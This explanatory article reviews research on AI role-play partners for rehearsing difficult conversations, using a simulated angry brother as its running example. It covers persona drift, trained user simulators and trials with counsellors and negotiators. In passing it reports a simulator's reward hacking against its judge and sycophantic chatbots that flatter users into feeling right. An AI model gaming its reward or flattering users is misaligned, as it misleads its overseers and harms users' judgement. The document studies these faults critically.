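| Instruction naming the behaviour, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

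None of these methods stopped the drift. The percentages come from a statistical model's estimate of the decline after turn 8, when corrections could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, students with the most specific instructions lost an average of 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 lost without correction. Most of their loss came before the first correction, so starting earlier may help.

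Correcting the character only after it drifted had no clear overall advantage over correcting it on a fixed schedule. Students who got reminders or the whole persona this way also typically needed four or five corrections instead of three. Leins and colleagues suggest that such a trigger always acts late, because the character has to drift first. For a developer with little time, repeating the whole persona every few turns is easier.

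A more specific instruction for Colin might read: "Ruth has repeated her refusal and offered nothing new. You still need the money by Friday. Do not reassure her." This sounds promising, but the result for students may not carry over to an angry brother.

The friend in the experiment was a sympathetic listener who asked short questions, and nobody tried to talk the student out of having ADHD, whereas Ruth is trying to change Colin's behaviour. Colin's anger also conflicts more directly with the habits of an assistant than the student's distraction does, so the model may have a stronger tendency to drop it.

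Colin also has no ready-made scale. The specific instructions were based on the same 18 symptoms used to measure their success, so the students may have learned to display what the judges were counting. A developer who wrote a checklist of Colin's behaviour would face the same risk. If it included "mentions past grievances", Colin might bring up his childhood in every line.

The most serious difference is that the corrections pulled each student back to their behavior in the first four turns. A monitor of this kind would keep Colin soft if he began too softly, and if he began furious, it would treat any later calm as an error, even if Ruth had earned it by offering to ring the garage. The monitor would need to judge how Colin should respond to Ruth's latest words, which is harder than comparing him with his earlier self.

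A smaller change is to relabel the transcript from the point of view of the model about to speak. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) addresses *echoing*, in which a character takes on the role of the person it is talking to. Before each turn, the program labels every earlier line as coming from "self" or "partner". Human checkers found echoing in 9–82% of conversations with an ordinary transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels.

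The labels also made characters' answers about their worries and emotions more stable. Their effect on answers about motives was less dependable, with no reliable improvement for DeepSeek. The method takes little work, and it may stop Colin from giving Ruth advice as if he were her counsellor. But all the conversations were between models, and Colin can still give in even when the labels make clear which lines are his.

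### Training a model to be the other person

Other methods change the model itself. Steering with the user role vector made one model write more like a user, but it also halved the difference between the model's reactions to good and bad conversations. Retraining takes more work, but it can teach a model from examples of what people did.

Naous and colleagues briefly summarized what the user wanted in each of 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations, then trained base models to produce the user's next message. When the assistant offered to help with something else, their larger model kept to its original question in 95% of trials, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It was also a more demanding user. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on programming and mathematics tasks when a copy of itself played the user, but 57.4% when the trained model did.

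One drawback of this stubbornness is that the trained model often added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a program. Playing Colin, it might invent a third loan. The model also imitates users in general and was not trained to follow a persona. Naous and colleagues warn that it may be more prone to toxic language than an ordinary assistant because it comes from a base model.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) address the missing personas in a larger project, *OdysSim*. They trained models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including online discussions and fictional role-play. Where a source didn't describe the speakers, a model wrote a profile and a goal for them using only the first 60% of the conversation, so that the profile couldn't reveal how the conversation ended. A Colin prompt likewise describes a person with a goal and leaves open whether they achieve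 it.

The resulting model has only 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but in a customer-service test its reactions matched those of real users almost as closely as real users matched one another (93.2 against 93.5). When another model judged its replies during training, the simulator learned tricks that raised its score without making it more like a person, a problem called *reward hacking*. The researchers built detectors that reduced the problem. A developer who rewards a model for sounding angry could face it too, since swearing in every sentence may be the quickest way to a high score.

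Phan and colleagues, at Meta, trained for difficult behaviour directly. They derived 13 patterns from users' reports of why they had sent each message. These included judging by undisclosed criteria, gradually asking for more, and not cooperating with requests for clarification. During training, a simulated customer had to show a chosen pattern and was scored on whether it did so and on timing and naturalness. The pattern also had to fit the facts, so a customer could withhold only information it had.

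In one study, an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed its tasks with 63.6% of real users and 82.4–84.4% of customers played by leading general-purpose models, so prompted customers are still too easy in late 2026. Two small models with no training as users were too hard, and the agent's success rate with them was about 15 points lower than with real users. With every simulator trained for the job, the agent's rate was within 10.3 points of the human rate. Success rate measures only overall difficulty, though, and a simulator could match the human rate by being obstructive at the wrong moments.

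The training reward also matters. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compares a reward for matching the content of the real user's reply with a reward for being hard to tell apart from the real user. Only the second made the simulator significantly more human-like than it already was after imitation training. Neither reward is designed to make a character resistant.

### When consistency becomes the reward

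In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for staying in character. They had seen simulated patients go from clinically depressed to cheerful within a few turns. In earlier work they cite, a teacher persuaded a simulated student to adopt whichever learning style was easiest to teach.

They defined three kinds of consistency. A line can fit or contradict the persona, it can fit or contradict the character's earlier lines, and the conversation so far can support the right or wrong answers to questions about the character. They used the first kind as the reward:

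C = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ)

P is the persona, rₜ is the character's line in turn t, and T is the number of lines. J is a judge model's verdict, 1 if the line fits the persona and 0 otherwise. If four of Colin's five lines fit, he would score 0.8.

After this training, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% when it played students and 37.6% when it played patients. Its consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns, so the training seems to help with drift as well as early collapse.

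The judge's verdict depends only on the persona and Colin's line, not on Ruth's words, which is a weakness when training a role-play partner. If the persona describes Colin as angry, a softer line may score 0 whether Ruth has just offered help or insulted him. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or mind. The training could therefore make Colin more resistant but insensitive to what Ruth says.

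A developer could give the judge Ruth's latest message and the conditions under which Colin yields, so that it assesses whether his reply to her fits his character. Liu and colleagues came closer to this when they trained ResistClient by rewarding resistance that suited the client and the moment.

### Learning from real police encounters

Most of this training uses conversations with computers or dialogue that models wrote. *DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real encounters between police officers and civilians, so that officers can practise calming people down. The researchers selected 1,500 encounters, with 285,887 turns of speech, from about 5,000 online videos. They trained five small models on 1,350 of the encounters to give the civilian's reply and tested them on the rest.

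The table shows realism scores out of 100 from two judge models. Gemini 2.5 Flash received a prompt with examples but no extra training.

| Model playing the civilian | Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating | GPT-5.4's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B before training | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B after training | 62.1 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4 | 54.1 |

A police instructor and a crisis specialist agreed with this order. Across 12 scenarios, they gave the trained Qwen 4.28 out of 5 and Gemini 3.90, while both untrained models they rated scored below 2.31. Training most improved natural speech and staying in role. The small Qwen model also answered in 0.38 seconds, compared with 3.5 for Gemini, and fast replies matter in a heated argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, so a current one might do better.

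In one sample exchange, an officer orders a driver out of the car. The untrained Qwen answers, "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request," while the trained one says, "I ain't getting out!" Both refuse, but the untrained model sounds like an assistant, so a higher realism score doesn't necessarily mean a more resistant character.

The main test can't show whether these civilians respond to good policing, because it uses the officer's recorded lines, which stay the same whatever the model replies. In a second test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a live officer, and the trained Qwen ranked first among the models for realism and for how often the encounter calmed down. Without a clumsy officer for comparison, though, this test can't show whether the civilian is responding to skilful words or just calms down too easily. Hasan and colleagues also say that nobody has yet shown that practising with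 these models improves officers' decisions.

The choice of recordings also adds bias. The researchers kept only videos with enough escalation, and people may be more likely to post a dramatic arrest than a polite conversation about a broken light. A simulated civilian trained on these videos might be too hostile for an ordinary traffic stop. Recordings for Colin would be hard to find at all, because few families publish videos of their arguments about money.

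### Testing whether the character listens

Whichever method a developer chooses, the test should vary what the learner says. *When Clients Stop Following* does this by pairing 30 client profiles with three AI counsellors. Human raters then judge, among other things, whether the client's emotion rose, fell or stayed the same.

To test Colin, the developer can pause a conversation and continue it many times from the same point, with Ruth's next line either an attack or an acknowledgement. Everything before that line is identical, so a consistent difference in his replies must come from what she said. Someone who doesn't know which method produced the replies should score each one separately for whether he still wants the money and how hostile he sounds.

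Running the same test before and after a change shows what the change makes worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that Colin resists after 60% of attacks and 20% of acknowledgements. The developer adds a reminder to stay angry, and the figures rise to 95% and 90%. His sensitivity (the gap between the two figures) has dropped from 40 points to 5, even though the rise in his level (their average) from 40% to 92.5% looks like a success.

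The number of runs matters too. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs for each kind of line, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

If the rates are 90% and 50%, ten runs of each give a difference of 40 points with a margin of error of 36, which is almost useless. Forty runs of each reduce the margin to 18. The developer should also repeat the test after three exchanges and after fifteen, since Colin might listen at first and later give the same answer to everything.

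None of this shows how much a real brother would soften. A comparison like the stance gap D would need recordings of real arguments. Without them, Ruth may be the best available judge. She can read a dozen of the simulated Colin's replies before she starts and cross out the ones her brother would never say.

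## What an easy opponent teaches the person practising

People who practise a conversation tend to repeat whatever worked last time. If Colin gives in to everything Ruth says, her bad habits seem to work as well as her good ones.

### Ten tries of each opening

Suppose Ruth also wants her brother to start repaying what he already owes. She could open by blaming him ("You only ever ring when you want something") or by making a specific request ("Could you send me 40 pounds on the first of each month?"). She tries each opening ten times. The figures are invented.

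| Partner | Agrees after blame | Agrees after a specific request | Average successes in ten tries of each | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real Colin | 10% | 40% | 1 and 4 | 3 |
| A soft Colin | 80% | 85% | 8 and 8.5 | 0.5 |

Chance makes the soft Colin even less informative than these averages suggest. The specific request would succeed more often than blame in about 92% of such experiments with the real Colin, but in only half of those with the soft one. Blame would come out ahead in 27% of the experiments with the soft Colin, so Ruth could practise twenty times, record the results accurately and still conclude that she should blame him.

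The margin-of-error formula for testing a character also applies to Ruth's tally. She needs about 14 tries of each opening with the real Colin, but about 440 with the soft one, before the gap between the openings is larger than its margin of error.

The soft Colin also gives her false expectations. She comes away thinking that blame works eight times in ten, when it will work on her brother once in ten. Agreeing too often is a separate fault from the narrow gap, which shows that Colin is not sensitive enough to how she asks, and a practice partner can have either fault alone. A Colin who agreed to 50% of blaming openings and 80% of specific requests would be much too easy, but the gap would still be three successes in ten.

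Real learners don't rely only on a tally. Ruth has argued with her brother all her life and may know that blame is unkind even when it works. But a partner's approval can become a goal in itself. In *Conversate* (Daryanto, Ding and colleagues, 2025), 19 people practised job interviews with an AI and then revised their answers in discussion with it. One said that after repeated requests for improvements, she would start thinking about "what would get the AI to sign off" instead of the best answer. That AI was hard to satisfy, and with an easy one the same habit would lead her to stop improving her answers much sooner.

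### What trainee counsellors learned from resistant patients

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a partner's reactions shape what people learn. The researchers built a training system called CARE and tried it with 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain, all with less than a year's experience.

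Each novice completed a 75-minute online session. After a short tutorial, they had a ten-minute text chat with a simulated patient who was lonely over the holidays. They then practised for 20 minutes with a second patient, a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children again. The last ten minutes were a test with a third patient, a young adult with low mood and family problems. The researchers randomly assigned the novices to practise alone or with feedback from another model, which pointed out strengths and weaknesses in their messages and suggested better wording.

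GPT-4o played all three patients, following rules that experienced counsellors had helped to write. These patients were not soft opponents, because the rules called for them to resist suggestions and be reluctant to open up.

Programs then measured what share of each novice's messages showed a particular skill or fault. A reflection repeats back something the patient has said, to show the counsellor has understood. The table shows the change from the first chat to the last, in percentage points.

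| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (d = −0.52) | +5.4 (d = 0.23) |
| Good reflections | +1.4 (d = 0.18) | +3.7 (d = 0.32) |
| Good questions | +2.4 (d = 0.12) | +6.6 (d = 0.36) |
| Unsuitable suggestions | −5.9 (d = −0.39) | −5.5 (d = −0.28) |

Cohen's d divides the change in the average by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. A fall of 9.6 points with a d of −0.52 implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

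In the group that practised without feedback, only the changes in empathy and unsuitable suggestions were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. In the group with feedback, only the improvements in reflections and questions were significant. The two groups' changes in empathy differed by 15 points (d = 0.72), but their changes in unsuitable suggestions were almost identical.

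Louie and colleagues think the novices learned both lessons from the patients. The patients resisted suggestions, so the novices made fewer unsuitable ones. But the patients responded the same way to empathetic and unempathetic messages, so novices without feedback had no reason to stay empathetic. One rule even required patients to respond hesitantly to encouragement, which may have made warmth seem useless.

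This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation, because the researchers randomised feedback and not how the patients reacted. They also suggest another possible cause, that the last patient was less open about her feelings, which led novices to ask for information instead of expressing empathy. Everyone met the three patients in the same order, so any change between the first and last chats could partly reflect differences between those two patients. The advantage of feedback is more certain, because both groups talked to the same patients.

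The novices' accounts of their own work also complicate the explanation. After the last chat, 48% of those who had practised without feedback said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of those who had received feedback. Some of those without feedback described repeatedly rephrasing the same solution to persuade the patient. The patients' refusals may have reduced the number of bad suggestions without changing the novices' belief that a counsellor should offer solutions.

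A warm reply from the patient could also outweigh the feedback. One novice still thought the patient should speak with a religious leader because the patient had responded openly to the idea. A soft patient, who welcomes all advice, would constantly give this kind of encouragement.

Louie and colleagues conclude that a patient who reacts to the counsellor may be enough to discourage a bad strategy, but that learning a better one seems to require feedback. The trial doesn't fully support the second claim. None of the patients rewarded empathy, so the trial can't show whether a patient who did would have taught counsellors empathy without feedback.

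The novices who practised alone became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale (d = 0.44), even as their empathy fell. On average, they underestimated their rank in these skills by 11.6 percentile points before practice and overestimated it by 5.7 afterwards. A developer who asks learners only whether they feel better prepared could therefore miss a decline in their performance.

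One novice liked the resistant patients' "stubbornness" as a gentle introduction to difficult clients, while another found them cold and became discouraged. A third said the patient seemed stuck "in a loop" of polite refusals, and that most real people would praise the idea and promise to try it, just to end the discussion. Counsellors find this outwardly compliant resistance the hardest kind to recognise. A realistic partner should therefore sometimes say yes without meaning it, and a learner who counts every yes as a success will learn the wrong lesson.

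### Two earlier trials

The trial of *Rehearsal*, the conflict-practice system, is the only one of the three whose final test was with a human. All 40 participants watched a four-minute lecture on conflict strategies and received a written summary. Half then practised up to three simulated conflicts. After each message, the system offered alternative wordings and could show how the other person might respond to them.

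For the test, Shaikh and colleagues gave each participant a new conflict and ten turns of text chat with a researcher who didn't know how that participant had trained. The participants had no help and knew they were talking to a real person. The table shows how often the average participant used four strategies.

| Strategy | Lecture only | Lecture and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing what each side needs | 1.5 | 3.0 |
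| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threatening or coercing | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appealing to rules or rights | 0.5 | About 0 |

The groups did not differ reliably on a quiz about the same strategies, so practice mainly helped people use what the lecture had taught them. Practice didn't make them complacent either. After the live conflict, both groups rated themselves as less cooperative and more forceful than they had at the start.

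However, the human opponent was a researcher following a plan, who began aggressively, retaliated against threats and softened in response to repeated cooperation, much as the simulated opponents did. The trial therefore shows that the skill transfers to a human opponent who follows the same theory. A brother who takes every sign of understanding as weakness would be a harder test.

Shaikh and colleagues also compared different versions of the simulated opponent, though not for their effect on learning. Two of the researchers ranked the versions' replies by how useful they would be for teaching conflict, without knowing which version had written each one. A model with a plain prompt began offering solutions even when the user had offered none. A second version, which scored how close the conflict was to being resolved but had no theory of what should change that score, hardly moved whatever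 the user tried. The full system, which had both the score and the theory, fell between the two.

The comparison used a score of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, and so on, averaged over all replies.

| Version | First three messages | Last three messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Score only, too stubborn | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Full system | 0.58 | 0.82 |

In the opening messages, the plainly prompted opponent was as convincing as the full system, so Ruth might approve a soft Colin after reading his first few replies and discover the problem only later in the rehearsal.

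In *IMBUE* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), 86 people practised difficult conversations from their own lives, such as asking a demanding boss for time off. Everyone received a worksheet from a therapy manual on how to describe a problem, express feelings and ask for something while staying focused and confident. GPT-4 played the other person, with instructions to be hard to convince. Half of the participants also received suggestions and ratings for each message.

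In a test without help, skill rose by 17.6% in the group that had trained with feedback and by 0.1% in the group that had trained without it. But the test partner was again a chatbot, and the model that scored the test had also given the feedback. The feedback group had spent the training revising its messages to meet that model's criteria, so the test may exaggerate how much better they would do with a real boss.

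Practice alone raised people's confidence about the conversation by 16.9% and reduced their fear by 25.1%, although their measured skill hardly changed. Practice with feedback raised confidence by 43.6% and reduced fear by 40.8%.

Before the trial, Lin and colleagues collected example conversations that ended after ten replies, or sooner if the chatbot agreed. In the trial itself, the researchers asked for ten replies, but their instructions included a question about what to do if the chatbot agreed before then, so they must have expected this.

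If agreement ends the exercise, a soft partner also reduces the amount of practice. Let p be the chance that he agrees after any one reply. With a limit of ten replies, the average number the learner writes is

[1 − (1 − p)^10] / p

This comes to about 6.5 replies if p is 10%, but only two if p is 50%. The rehearsal should therefore not end just because Colin agrees. Ruth could go on to settle the date of the first payment, or practise what to say when he misses it.

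### What the trials leave open

The three trials answer different questions.

| System | People | What researchers randomised | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rehearsal* | 40 | Practice with feedback, in addition to a lecture | Human, without help |
| IMBUE | 86 | Feedback, in addition to practice | Chatbot, without help |
| CARE | 94 | Feedback, in addition to practice | Chatbot, without help |

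These trials support adding feedback to practice, and *Rehearsal* shows that the combination can improve behaviour towards a person. But none of the trials randomly assigned people to a soft or resistant partner and then tested them with a human, so they do not measure how much learning is lost when the partner is too easy.

A trial of that question would need at least three kinds of partner: one who nearly always agrees, one who nearly always refuses, and one who reacts to what the learner says. Learners should receive no feedback, because it could hide the differences between the partners. The human in the final test should not know which partner each learner had, and should respond in ways that the training did not reward.

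A trial comparing the three partners would have to be larger than the existing trials. A simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 16/d² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. An effect of 0.4 therefore needs about 100 people per group, or 300 for the three partners. With only 20 people per group, as in *Rehearsal*, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or more, which is very large for half an hour's practice.

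Feedback doesn't reliably make up for a soft partner, because the model giving it may be soft too. When one user of the interview system disagreed with its criticism, the model gave way, though she had wanted it to explain what prompted the criticism. The feedback in CARE, by contrast, could be too harsh. One novice received suggestions for improvement on six of seven messages and felt that nothing would satisfy the AI.

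### When the adviser always agrees

Research on advice offers stronger evidence of how agreement affects people in a conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

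The people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Their sense of being right was 62% and 43% stronger, and their willingness to repair the conflict was 28% and 21% lower.

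These figures compare flattering replies with an alternative, which in the imagined disputes told people that they were in the wrong, as most human readers of the original story had judged. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less certain, and not only from flattery making them more certain. The researchers also measured what people intended to do but did not check whether they later apologised.

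A preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests one possible reason for the effect. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than the non-sycophantic replies did. Whether a sycophantic reply was warm or neutral made no significant difference to its effect on people's certainty and willingness to repair. The effect was also about the same whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI. Making Colin sound gruffer but leaving him just as ready to agree may therefore not solve the problem.

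Unlike an adviser, though, a role-play partner speaks as Colin and can put his side of the argument. Even a soft Colin may remind Ruth that he can't work without the van, which a flattering adviser might leave out. On the other hand, agreement may be more convincing when it seems to come from the person she is arguing with. If the simulated Colin says "You're right, I've been selfish", Ruth could become more certain than any adviser would make her, and angrier when her real brother doesn't say it. Cheng and colleagues did not test either possibility.

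People also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Stanford's article about the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, reports that people rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective. In the same article, Cheng worries that people will "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". This is a reasonable fear, but the experiments only measured judgements after a single conversation or reply, so they don't show whether people lose these skills.

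### What users notice

People rehearsing a conversation sometimes notice that their partner is too easy. Daryanto and colleagues report that one user found the AI interviewer too "positive or receptive to every answer". He said that human interviewers sometimes just move on without a sign of approval. He wanted more variety in its tone and suggested that a friend could read out its questions to bring back some of the pressure. But 17 of the 19 users thought the system would prepare them adequately for real interviews.

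Some interviewees made similar complaints about Trucey, the negotiation coach in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, even though the researchers had set up its simulated boss to be mean and resistant. Five of the 15 interviewees accepted the idea of rehearsing with an AI but wanted harder scenarios and "stricter pushbacks", and described Trucey as too "agreeable" and "too optimistic". Six others rejected AI rehearsal altogether, partly because they thought it could not reproduce the uncertainty of a real negotiation.

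Ruth may notice softness more easily in a rehearsal than in advice, because she knows how Colin normally behaves but has no such standard for an adviser. Someone preparing for a first job interview knows less about how interviewers behave, and may mistake constant approval for ordinary politeness.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 267 people prepared for a negotiation with Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook. Fear of negotiating, measured on a five-point scale, fell by 0.19 with Trucey and 0.10 with the handbook, and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. These differences were small, and the one between Trucey and the handbook was negligible. The handbook did more for people's sense of being capable and in control at work. Nobody negotiated with a person afterwards, so the experiment can't show who was better prepared.

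### The case for an easy start

A soft partner may still be useful to someone who would otherwise avoid the conversation. If an agreeable Colin helps Ruth say "I'm not going to lend you money again" aloud for the first time, she has gained something even if his answer is unrealistic.

Several users of the interview system said practising with an AI made them less afraid of judgement. One liked being able to "make your mistakes behind the scenes", and another said practising with something non-judgemental prepared her for something judgemental. Some found it easier to repeat an answer until they were happy with it. People who practised alone with IMBUE also became more confident and less afraid. But everyone in that trial practised with a chatbot and had the worksheet, so it's unclear how much the practice itself helped.

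However, practice can be low-stakes even when the partner resists. The interview users were mostly glad that no human was watching them, and a strict interviewer wouldn't change that. IMBUE instructed its chatbot to be hard to convince, and people's fear still fell. Ruth can start again after a disastrous call with a stubborn simulated Colin, and her real brother will never know. The argument for an easy partner is strongest for people who find even private practice with a stubborn chatbot too much, or who give up after one harsh reply.

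The developer can raise the difficulty in steps for them. The clinical experts whom Lin and colleagues consulted said that practising simpler or less emotional situations helps with harder ones. In the trial, each participant brought two difficult situations and trained on the easier one. Those who received feedback also used the skills well in the harder situation, but most of the improvements in confidence and emotion did not reliably carry over to it. So Ruth may need to rebuild her confidence at each new level, even if she already knows what to say. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether it is better to start with the easier situation, because nobody began with the harder one.

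Even if Colin is easy to persuade, he can teach her which opening to use, as long as he responds differently to different openings. In this invented plan, he becomes less likely to agree to her request at each stage.

| Stage | Agrees after blame | Agrees after a specific request | Level of resistance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 35% | 30 points |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 55% | 30 points |
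| 3 | 10% | 40% | 75% | 30 points |

At every stage, if Ruth tries each opening ten times, the specific request succeeds on average three more times than blame does. The first Colin is lenient enough to keep her practising, but he already responds better to a request than to blame. By the third stage, she has also learned that a good request will fail more often than it succeeds.

The developer needs a rule for when to move her up a stage. If she advances whenever Colin agrees, she can leave the first stage by blaming him, because he gives in to blame half the time. It would be better to move her up once she regularly makes specific requests and feels ready for a more difficult Colin. She should also be able to go back a stage, or use the safeword to stop. For the last few rehearsals before the real call, she should practise with the third Colin, who refuses as often as her brother does.
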